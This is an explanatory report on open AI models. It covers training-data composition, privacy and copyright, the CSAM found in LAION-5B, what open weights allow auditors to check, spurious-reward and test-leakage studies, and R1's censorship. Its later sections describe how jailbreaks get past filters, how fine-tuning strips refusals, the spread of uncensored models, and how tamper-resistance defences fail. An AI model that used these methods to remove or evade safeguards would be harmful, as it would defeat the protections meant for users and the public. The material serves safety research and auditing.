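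Ai2 sorted its web pages into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, it trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes. It then fitted equations that predicted test results from the mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted results. That mix had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, training on it gave worse results than training on the web's natural proportions on only 13 of 54 tests.

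Within each topic, Ai2 dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Web pages make up 76% of the final Dolma 3 mix, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.04%. Ai2 used small models to help choose the mix. The largest Olmo 3 model has about 1,000 times as many parameters as those models, so Ai2 had to assume that a mix that works well for a small model also works well for a large one.

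Outsiders may not be able to reproduce a dataset exactly, even when the data is published. *SwaFlow* (2026), a project that trained its own models on Dolma 3, found that repeated passages in the dataset are marked for removal, without instructions for removing them. The project left these passages in, which affects 14.3% of its documents but only 1.63% of the text.

### Post-training data and real conversations

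Ai2's open post-training data include the Tülu 3 collection and Dolci, the collection it made for Olmo 3. For Dolci, Ai2 discarded examples with non-commercial or unclear licences.

A small share of Dolci's prompts comes from real conversations, which seem to be unusually useful. In one experiment, Ai2 started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 more from one other source at a time. Prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, raised the model's score on a chat test from 19.0 to 38.5, more than any other source did.

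Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face from April 2023 to May 2024. Users did not need an account, but they had to accept an agreement about data collection and sharing, then confirm their acceptance. The first full release had 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

Researchers outside the large AI companies rarely see data like this. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations. But WildChat's users are probably not typical, because the service was free and anonymous. Automated tools flagged more than 10% of their messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

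The team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifying details. It listed ten languages that the software covered, but the conversations are in 68. It also replaced each IP address with a hash and published the hash alongside the user's country, state and browser details. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could use this information to link conversations by the same person.

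*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) has since used the hashed addresses and locations in a later, larger release to link conversations and study how people's use of chatbots changes over time. Its results about individual users come with a warning, because addresses can change and several people can share one. But even imperfect links weaken anonymity. If someone asks for help with a CV in one conversation and describes an illness in another, the two together may identify them even if neither would alone.

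A user can agree to publish their own messages, but they can't consent for a colleague whose email they paste into the chat.

### Copyright and personal data

FineWeb and the first version of Dolma are under ODC-By, an open licence that covers the collection but not the documents in it. The people who wrote those documents still hold the copyright, so anyone who trains on them without permission must rely on an exception in copyright law.

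Courts are still working out how far those exceptions go. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, while other developers must respect an author's opt-out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) lists a case about creating an AI training dataset, scheduled at Germany's Federal Court of Justice for September 2026, and an EU Court of Justice case that was still pending in October.

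Publishing a dataset makes it easier for people to object to its contents. EleutherAI's Pile, an early open dataset, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts how the Pile went offline after criticism over copyright. A company that keeps its training data secret may have used the same books, but authors may need a lawsuit to find out. Copyright law can therefore discourage developers from publishing their data, even though publication would help authors enforce their rights.

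Licences can also restrict the use of text that models write. Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of maths texts rewritten by Llama, but Llama's licence added conditions, so Ai2 made its own version with Alibaba's Qwen3. In small training trials, the replacement raised a maths score by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. A similar replacement for a coding dataset did worse than the original, with a gain of 5.0 points instead of 10.3.

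Personal data is a separate problem, because information can be public without being suitable for training. FineWeb replaces email addresses and public IP addresses but leaves names and life stories. For its PDFs, Ai2 considered whether the author had meant to publish that type of document. This test allows a conference paper that names its authors and their employers, but excludes a bank statement. Ai2 used two language models to apply the test and removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

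### Websites that withdraw permission

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Companies and researchers usually treat it as a request, and it has no legal force of its own. Ai2's crawler for scientific PDFs obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls.

In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, tracked these requests across 14,000 websites whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and the first Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these datasets came from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI or archiving organisation. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, with news sites blocking the most.

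A site counts as restricted in these figures even if it blocks only OpenAI, so they don't show that open datasets have lost a third of their best text. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of tokens, while those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. Still, a later survey, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), found that 9.5% of the websites it examined blocked Common Crawl.

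Robots.txt is too crude to express what many site owners want. It lets them block particular crawlers but not particular uses of their content, so an owner who wants to stop commercial training may also shut out archives and academics. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that more than a third of identified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so blocking a bot to prevent training can also remove a site from search results. Terms of service can be more precise, but they often contradict robots.txt, and most crawlers do not read them. Longpre and colleagues found terms restricting crawling on sites that supplied 45% of C4.

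A new block also does not remove pages that Common Crawl has already collected. Developers can choose to honour it retroactively, as the Swiss team behind Apertus did by removing text from sites that had since opted out.

### Training only on openly licensed text

EleutherAI and researchers from more than a dozen other institutions tried to avoid the copyright problem altogether by collecting text that is in the public domain or has a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and code.

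Checking licences was much of the work. People often repost copyrighted material under a licence they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They left out several existing collections for this reason, and they also left out text written by language models. For web text, a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many of these notices applied only to a picture on the page, so people checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. The team also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 470,000 hours of openly licensed video.

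The team compared datasets by training identical small models on each. The Common Pile beat three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test. FineWeb was better on most tests, but the Common Pile did best on MMLU and ARC. It did poorly on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because few people put an open licence on blogs about hobbies or sport.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, such as the first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both on most tests.

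The experiment shows that openly licensed text can produce a model as good as those of 2023, but there may not be enough of it to train a leading model today. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection in German, with 155 billion tokens, about 1% as many as FineWeb.

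Using openly licensed text can still raise ethical questions, because many authors chose their licences before language models existed. Kandpal and colleagues also note that some licences require credit to the author, which is easy to give in a dataset but not in a model's answers.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, in March 2022. It consisted of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, which LAION had collected from Common Crawl. Developers had to download the images themselves. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the dataset.

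In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material and found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the databases contain only images already reported.

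Thiel could do this because LAION had published the dataset. Outsiders cannot run the same check on the training images of a closed image generator. But publication had also spread the links for 21 months, and anyone who had downloaded the full set of images might have illegal material on their computers. At about one suspected case per 1.8 million links, people checking samples by hand would almost certainly have missed this material.

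LAION withdrew the dataset within days of learning about the report. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. Child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, supplied lists of known material, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links without having to view the images. Some of the links were already dead.

The new version could not fix old copies of the dataset or models already trained on it. LAION could have prevented more of the harm by checking against such lists before the first release. Dataset builders still have no common standard for this screening. Casper and colleagues say that even blocking known risky websites is common but not standardised.

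## What outsiders can check when a model is open

Outsiders can test any public model by sending it prompts and studying the answers. They can also examine the model's internal computations if its weights are public, and search its training data if that is public, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Fully open models allow all three checks. Open-weight models usually come without their training data, and some of the best-known open-weight developers disclose less about training and testing than the large closed developers do.

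### Levels of access

An audit is a structured test of a model against some standard, ideally by people independent of its developer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that nobody can interpret an audit's results without knowing what the auditors could see. They distinguish four main levels of access:

- With black-box access, auditors send inputs and see only the outputs.
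- With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible token.
- With white-box access, they can read the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. They can also fine-tune the model and calculate gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly.
- With outside-the-box access, they see documents, training data, code or the results of the developer's own tests.

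Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. A fully open release adds most of the outside-the-box material, but not records of how people use the model. The table shows which questions outsiders can answer about each kind of model without special access from the developer.

| Audit question | Access needed | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
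| How often does the model get a set of questions wrong? | Black-box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a refusal come from the weights or from a separate filter? | White-box | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model know things it does not normally reveal? | White-box for the strongest evidence | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Did the test questions appear in the training data? | Training data | Only by inference | Only by inference | Yes |
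| What do people use the model for? | Usage records | Only if the developer reports it | No central record | No central record |

Black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend on which ones they think of, and they can easily miss a backdoor. A developer who knows the test can also train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with access to the weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past a safeguard. They can also fine-tune the model, which can reveal abilities it has but does not normally show, including dangerous ones.

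How much access auditors need is disputed. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated in their 2024 paper. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that such access works with any kind of model, carries less security risk and shows how the system behaves in practice. For example, auditors can find out whether a hiring model rejects more women than men by comparing its outputs for matched CVs, but they need more access to find out why.

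### How OlmoTrace searches the training data

In April 2025 Ai2 released OlmoTrace, a tool that highlights phrases in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Users can open the documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as the first system to do this in real time for a full training dataset of trillions of tokens. For Olmo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to post-training.

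The search is fast because Ai2 indexed the data in advance with a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it. For the text "the cat sat", the list would run "cat sat", "sat", "the cat sat". Passages that begin alike end up next to each other, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OlmoTrace then works in five steps:

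1. At each position in the answer, it looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest run of tokens with the answer. The tool does not let a match continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it drops any match contained in a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each match, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and prefers the lowest results, which usually belong to long phrases with rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 458-token answer has up to 23.
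3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer, using a standard search-engine formula called BM25. The colour of each highlight shows whether its best document has high, medium or low relevance.

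OlmoTrace compares wording and does not recognise facts, so a match can start in the middle of one fact and stop in the middle of the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an answer about Celine Dion, in which one match is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computing, on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server with no GPUs but 40 terabytes of fast disks. For an earlier version of the tool, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3.

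Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that a document caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain the same phrase, and the model could have put together a common phrase without learning it from any one of them. To test for a cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed, which is impractical when a single run costs millions of dollars. A method called influence functions estimates the effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues think it requires too much computation for datasets of this size.

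OlmoTrace can also miss a document that influenced an answer, for instance if the model paraphrased or translated it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with changed variable names. OlmoTrace beat another method on seven-token excerpts. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it trailed that method by about 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because every changed name breaks a match.

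*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OlmoTrace to study moral judgements by Olmo 2 32B in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. This could be partly because stating a decision takes fewer words than reasoning about it.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several families of downloadable models to show that many results about reinforcement learning might not hold beyond Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained ten models with GRPO, the algorithm behind Ai2's method for Olmo 3, and varied only the rule for rewarding answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

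| Reward | Which answers earned a point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the model's most common one in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a chosen wrong one | 24.1 |
| Random | A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Format | Answers in the requested format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet training a Qwen model with them produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Olmo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, while random or incorrect ones left its performance roughly unchanged. Llama models also mostly failed to benefit from random or incorrect rewards. Many earlier papers had tested new training methods only or mainly on Qwen, so the gains they reported might have had little to do with the methods.

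Random rewards can change a model because GRPO limits how far training may move a token's probability. Suppose the old probability is p and the limit is 20%. When rewards are random, training on average pushes the token's probability back up if it falls below 0.8p, and back down if it rises above 1.2p. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. If p is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel out. If p is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so training never pushes the token back down and it tends to become more likely. Random rewards therefore reinforce what the model was already likely to write.

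The two teams disagree about what Qwen was inclined to write. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code to solve maths problems, although it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of other answers. If every answer had contained code and accuracy had stayed at 60.9%, the gain would have been only 11.5 points. The habit explains the full 21.4-point gain only if the answers with code also became more accurate.

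Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had memorised the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data.

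The team then used a program to generate new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. On the 2025 AIME, which was written too late to be in the training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

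But leakage may not be the only cause. The experiment with new problems used long calculations, which are a different kind of task from competition problems, so it does not rule out other explanations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports similar effects on reasoning puzzles that showed no sign of leakage but that the models were already good at. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to changes in how varied a model's answers are. The paper treats its own training problems as new to Qwen because none came from Qwen's listed data sources, but a list of sources is weaker evidence than the data itself.

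Alibaba has not published that data. Ai2 searched Olmo 3's data for test questions and, as a control, trained the base model with random rewards. Ettinger and colleagues saw no improvement on any of their benchmarks, and they take this as evidence that they had removed the test questions. The control is weak on its own, because Olmo 2 had not benefited from random rewards either. Perhaps neither model had a useful habit for random rewards to strengthen.

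Published data also helps researchers test methods for detecting leaks. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tried its detector on Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, which Ai2 had trained on a known set of maths problems. All four of the detector's measures gave high confidence of leakage for Olmo 3, but two gave only moderate confidence for Olmo 2. The researchers could not have checked these results without Ai2's documentation.

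### Repeating an experiment

Wu and colleagues could test the earlier findings because both teams used the same downloadable weights. They repeated the original experiment and saw the same pattern, then changed the test problems. They also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low. The base model did much worse with the official chat template, the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so part of its apparent gain came from learning the format.

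Experiments on a closed model are harder to repeat. If the developer updates the model between experiments, a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the model or the method caused the difference. Repeating a model's training also requires the data and training details, as in Google's rerun of Olmo 3 7B.

### Political censorship in DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to answer many questions about Chinese politics. If its model, R1, were closed, users could not tell whether the refusals came from the model or from a filter on the website. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that the model also censors answers when people download it and run it privately.

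The team drew sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. It collected questions about these topics from Reddit and Twitter, and used GPT-4o to write roughly a tenth of the final set. To separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, the team then removed every question that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe. This step mattered because o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the questions in an existing dataset on the same subject.

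R1 censored its answers to about 10,030 of the remaining questions. In 97.3% of these cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. These figures do not measure how often R1 censors its answers, because the team kept only questions that triggered censorship.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a subtler kind of censorship in R1 by comparing its reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words related to the topic than the answer did. This comparison did not require access to the weights, since R1 shows its reasoning to users.

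In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether censored models have learned facts that their answers omit or misstate. They chose 90 questions that Qwen3 32B often answered falsely or evasively, and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. Over ten answers to each question, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The examples did not cover the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts before the fine-tuning.

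The team also used white-box access to detect false answers. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on unrelated examples in which the model was told to be truthful or deceptive. The probe could then recognise false answers about censored topics. But a black-box method worked at least as well. The researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model's judgements were almost as accurate as those of GPT-4.1 mini.

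Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found an activation pattern linked to the suppression of reasoning in models distilled from R1. Other groups have fine-tuned R1 to answer questions it used to avoid, without losing its reasoning ability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that open weights make it easier to separate what a model learned in training from what an outside filter enforces.

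### Why open weights are not transparency

These researchers had to run experiments and infer what the model had learned, because none of them found a written rule about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square in the weights. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people may be able to name. Most of the features tracked particular words in the text, and the team found no evidence that the tool was effective at uncovering hidden facts.

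Weights also reveal little about how a developer chose its data, which tests it ran or what risks it considered. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about such matters, using 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and evaluations, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has.

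The researchers asked companies to submit reports. Six did not, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, so the researchers collected public information on them instead. Companies could respond to the findings before the scores became final. The table gives scores for 11 of the 13 companies. The average for the four large closed developers is an estimate from the published group averages.

| Companies | Flagship model | Score out of 100 |
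|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Open-weight | 66 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Closed | About 40 on average |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Open-weight | 30 on average |
| Midjourney and xAI | Closed | 14 each |

Open-weight developers disclose more on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The three with the most influential models disclose less than the large closed developers. Publishing weights counts directly towards only one of the 100 indicators. The three highest-scoring companies, including IBM, mainly sell to businesses, which may demand more information.

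No company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Ai2, which publishes its data, is not in the index. Wu and colleagues had to infer the overlap for Qwen using half-finished maths problems.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used for training. The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into answering the researchers, and it does not measure how safe the company's models are.

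### Auditing closed models

Closed developers can give auditors deep access without publishing their weights. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues suggests a special API that would let auditors run any analysis but not copy the weights. Auditors could also work in secure research facilities, under legal agreements like those in other industries.

Outsiders can learn more from private access than from an open release. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it used OpenAI's transcripts of its agents' reasoning, which published weights would not have included.

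The disadvantage is that the developer decides who gets access and what they see, unless the law requires more. Other researchers usually cannot repeat the work. In January 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues reported that publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading closed models had mostly been limited to black-box access. Wan and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025, only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

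### Which models researchers study

Researchers often study small open models because larger ones are expensive to run, and the results may not apply to the most capable systems. Casademunt and colleagues used models that fit on one GPU for their main experiments. They considered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, but it gave false answers much less often than R1, so anyone using it as a substitute would have underestimated the censorship. Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

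Some findings carry over to larger models. Casademunt and colleagues tried their two best prompting methods on R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B, and both made the answers much more truthful. Although the weights were open, they did not try fine-tuning or other methods that work on the weights, because the models were too large. Better-funded groups can go further. Casper and colleagues, in their later paper on open-weight risks, credit the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

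Another objection is that few people audit open models even when they can. LAION-5B was public for 21 months before Thiel reported the illegal material in it. Researchers could have tested their reinforcement learning methods on Llama or Olmo from the start, but many relied on Qwen alone. Most of the Hub's millions of models will probably never have an independent audit. One audit can still help many people, because everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same model. The findings of Naseh and colleagues apply to every unmodified copy of the R1 version they tested.

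## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model gains control over most of its safeguards. Filters and account bans work only if whoever runs the model enforces them, and a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals. It is harder to teach a model knowledge that was left out of its training. In one experiment, models trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, but they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt.

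### Filters, monitoring and account bans

The developer of a closed model can add safeguards outside the weights. One program screens each prompt and another screens the answer, while staff look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same. Most people who use the largest open models rent them, so these safeguards could cover much of those models' use.

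The developer has little power to make hosts do this, though, and customers can move to a host that doesn't. Some hosts advertise their lack of restrictions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), describes how Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model without its refusals. That version has a reported refusal rate of 2.2%.

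A developer can also publish a filter for others to use. In 2024 Ai2 released WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. In *WildGuard* (2024), Han and colleagues reported that it recognised harmful prompts about as well as GPT-4. When they placed it between users and a chat model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

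A persistent user could still get past such a filter. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.976^50). A host that monitors accounts can stop that person after the first few tries, so filters work best with monitoring and bans. Someone who runs the model and the filter at home can keep trying or leave the filter out, which Casper and colleagues call trivial in their paper on open-weight risks. An open filter mainly helps people who want one, such as the maker of a homework app for children.

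People can have good reasons to run a model without a filter. For example, closed providers' filters hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in.

### Patches and withdrawals

When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, the change reached everyone who used the service. If gpt-oss had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. Hosting services might switch within days, while copies on private computers would stay as they were.

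A fault can also remain in models that others have built from the original. If IBM corrected a fault in Granite 3.1, the 146 models known to derive from it would keep the fault until their makers rebuilt them or applied their own fix. Many makers may have moved on to other projects.

Copies of a model also remain available after the original is withdrawn from the Hub, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. 10a Labs studied models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each. Most of the people who made these copies had only converted someone else's altered model into a format that runs on home computers.

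Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, so Hugging Face could remove many of them by acting against a few users. One of the three, which had posted 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs argues that such removals do not make the models unavailable, because copies exist under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

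Developers teach refusals in post-training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. They show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. This changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), call the change a "wrapper" around abilities that further fine-tuning can quickly revive.

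Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change the model's tendency to decline requests, not teach it chemistry or programming. With the weights, they can use the same tools that the developer used to create that tendency. The censored Qwen models in the previous section are a similar case. After they were fine-tuned on general examples of honesty, their answers included many facts that had previously been left out.

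*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models withstand tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. It tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for each kind. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

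All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3 70B, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise the score to 0.93, though this was the best result from 30 settings.

The limit on lost knowledge matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one attack reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request but give useless answers. Even with the limit, a high score does not prove that an answer would help anyone cause harm, because the grader judges how convincing the answer is, not whether the instructions would work.

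People can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may therefore need to test the model's safety again, even if the original developer tested it thoroughly.

### How many altered models are in circulation

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. The search produced 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards:

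- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 compressed copies
- 547 merged models
- 178 datasets

The models among them make up about 0.4% of the nearly three million on the Hub in August 2026.

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some technical knowledge. A program released that November automated most of the work, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Part of the increase could have happened without the program, since open models were becoming more popular, but more than half of the new altered models were made with it.

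Chinese models accounted for 1% of new altered repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has stayed near half since then. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide use of Qwen rather than a preference for Chinese models. That explanation is consistent with Qwen's lead in ordinary derivatives.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. This is close to the later total, but the two studies counted different things. The most downloaded model in the earlier study, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a pretrained model that Mistral released without safety training, so nobody had removed refusals from it. The study also found that only 16.5% of the models carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences.

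### Training models to resist tampering

Because ordinary refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to build models that resist further harmful training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen such defences and sorted them by aim. Anchoring defences are meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Self-destruction defences allow the model to become harmful but are meant to make it lose its general abilities at the same time, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

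Several defences of both kinds simulate an attack during training. If θ stands for the model's weights, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′).

The first term, L_align, measures how far the released model falls short of being safe and useful. θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and R is a penalty for properties the developer does not want those weights to have. In an anchoring defence, R penalises harmful answers after the attack, while in a self-destruction defence it penalises any usefulness that remains. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

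The weakness is that the developer must choose the simulated attack before release. That attack might last for one training step or a few dozen. An attacker can then download the model and train it for much longer, and the developer cannot respond.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

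On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defences made almost no difference. The defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The table shows four other results at that learning rate, where general ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability before | General ability after |
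|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA, an anchoring defence, kept Zephyr safe throughout the attack. But even before the attack, the defended model was much less capable than ordinary Zephyr, with an average accuracy of 0.425 compared with ordinary Zephyr's 0.664. On Qwen3, the attack made the model more harmful but also damaged its general ability, so the harmfulness score overstates the attacker's gain.

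The experiment used one set of harmful examples and ran each combination only once, so small differences between defences mean little. It also tested a simple attack, and a determined attacker could change the data or the training method as well as the duration.

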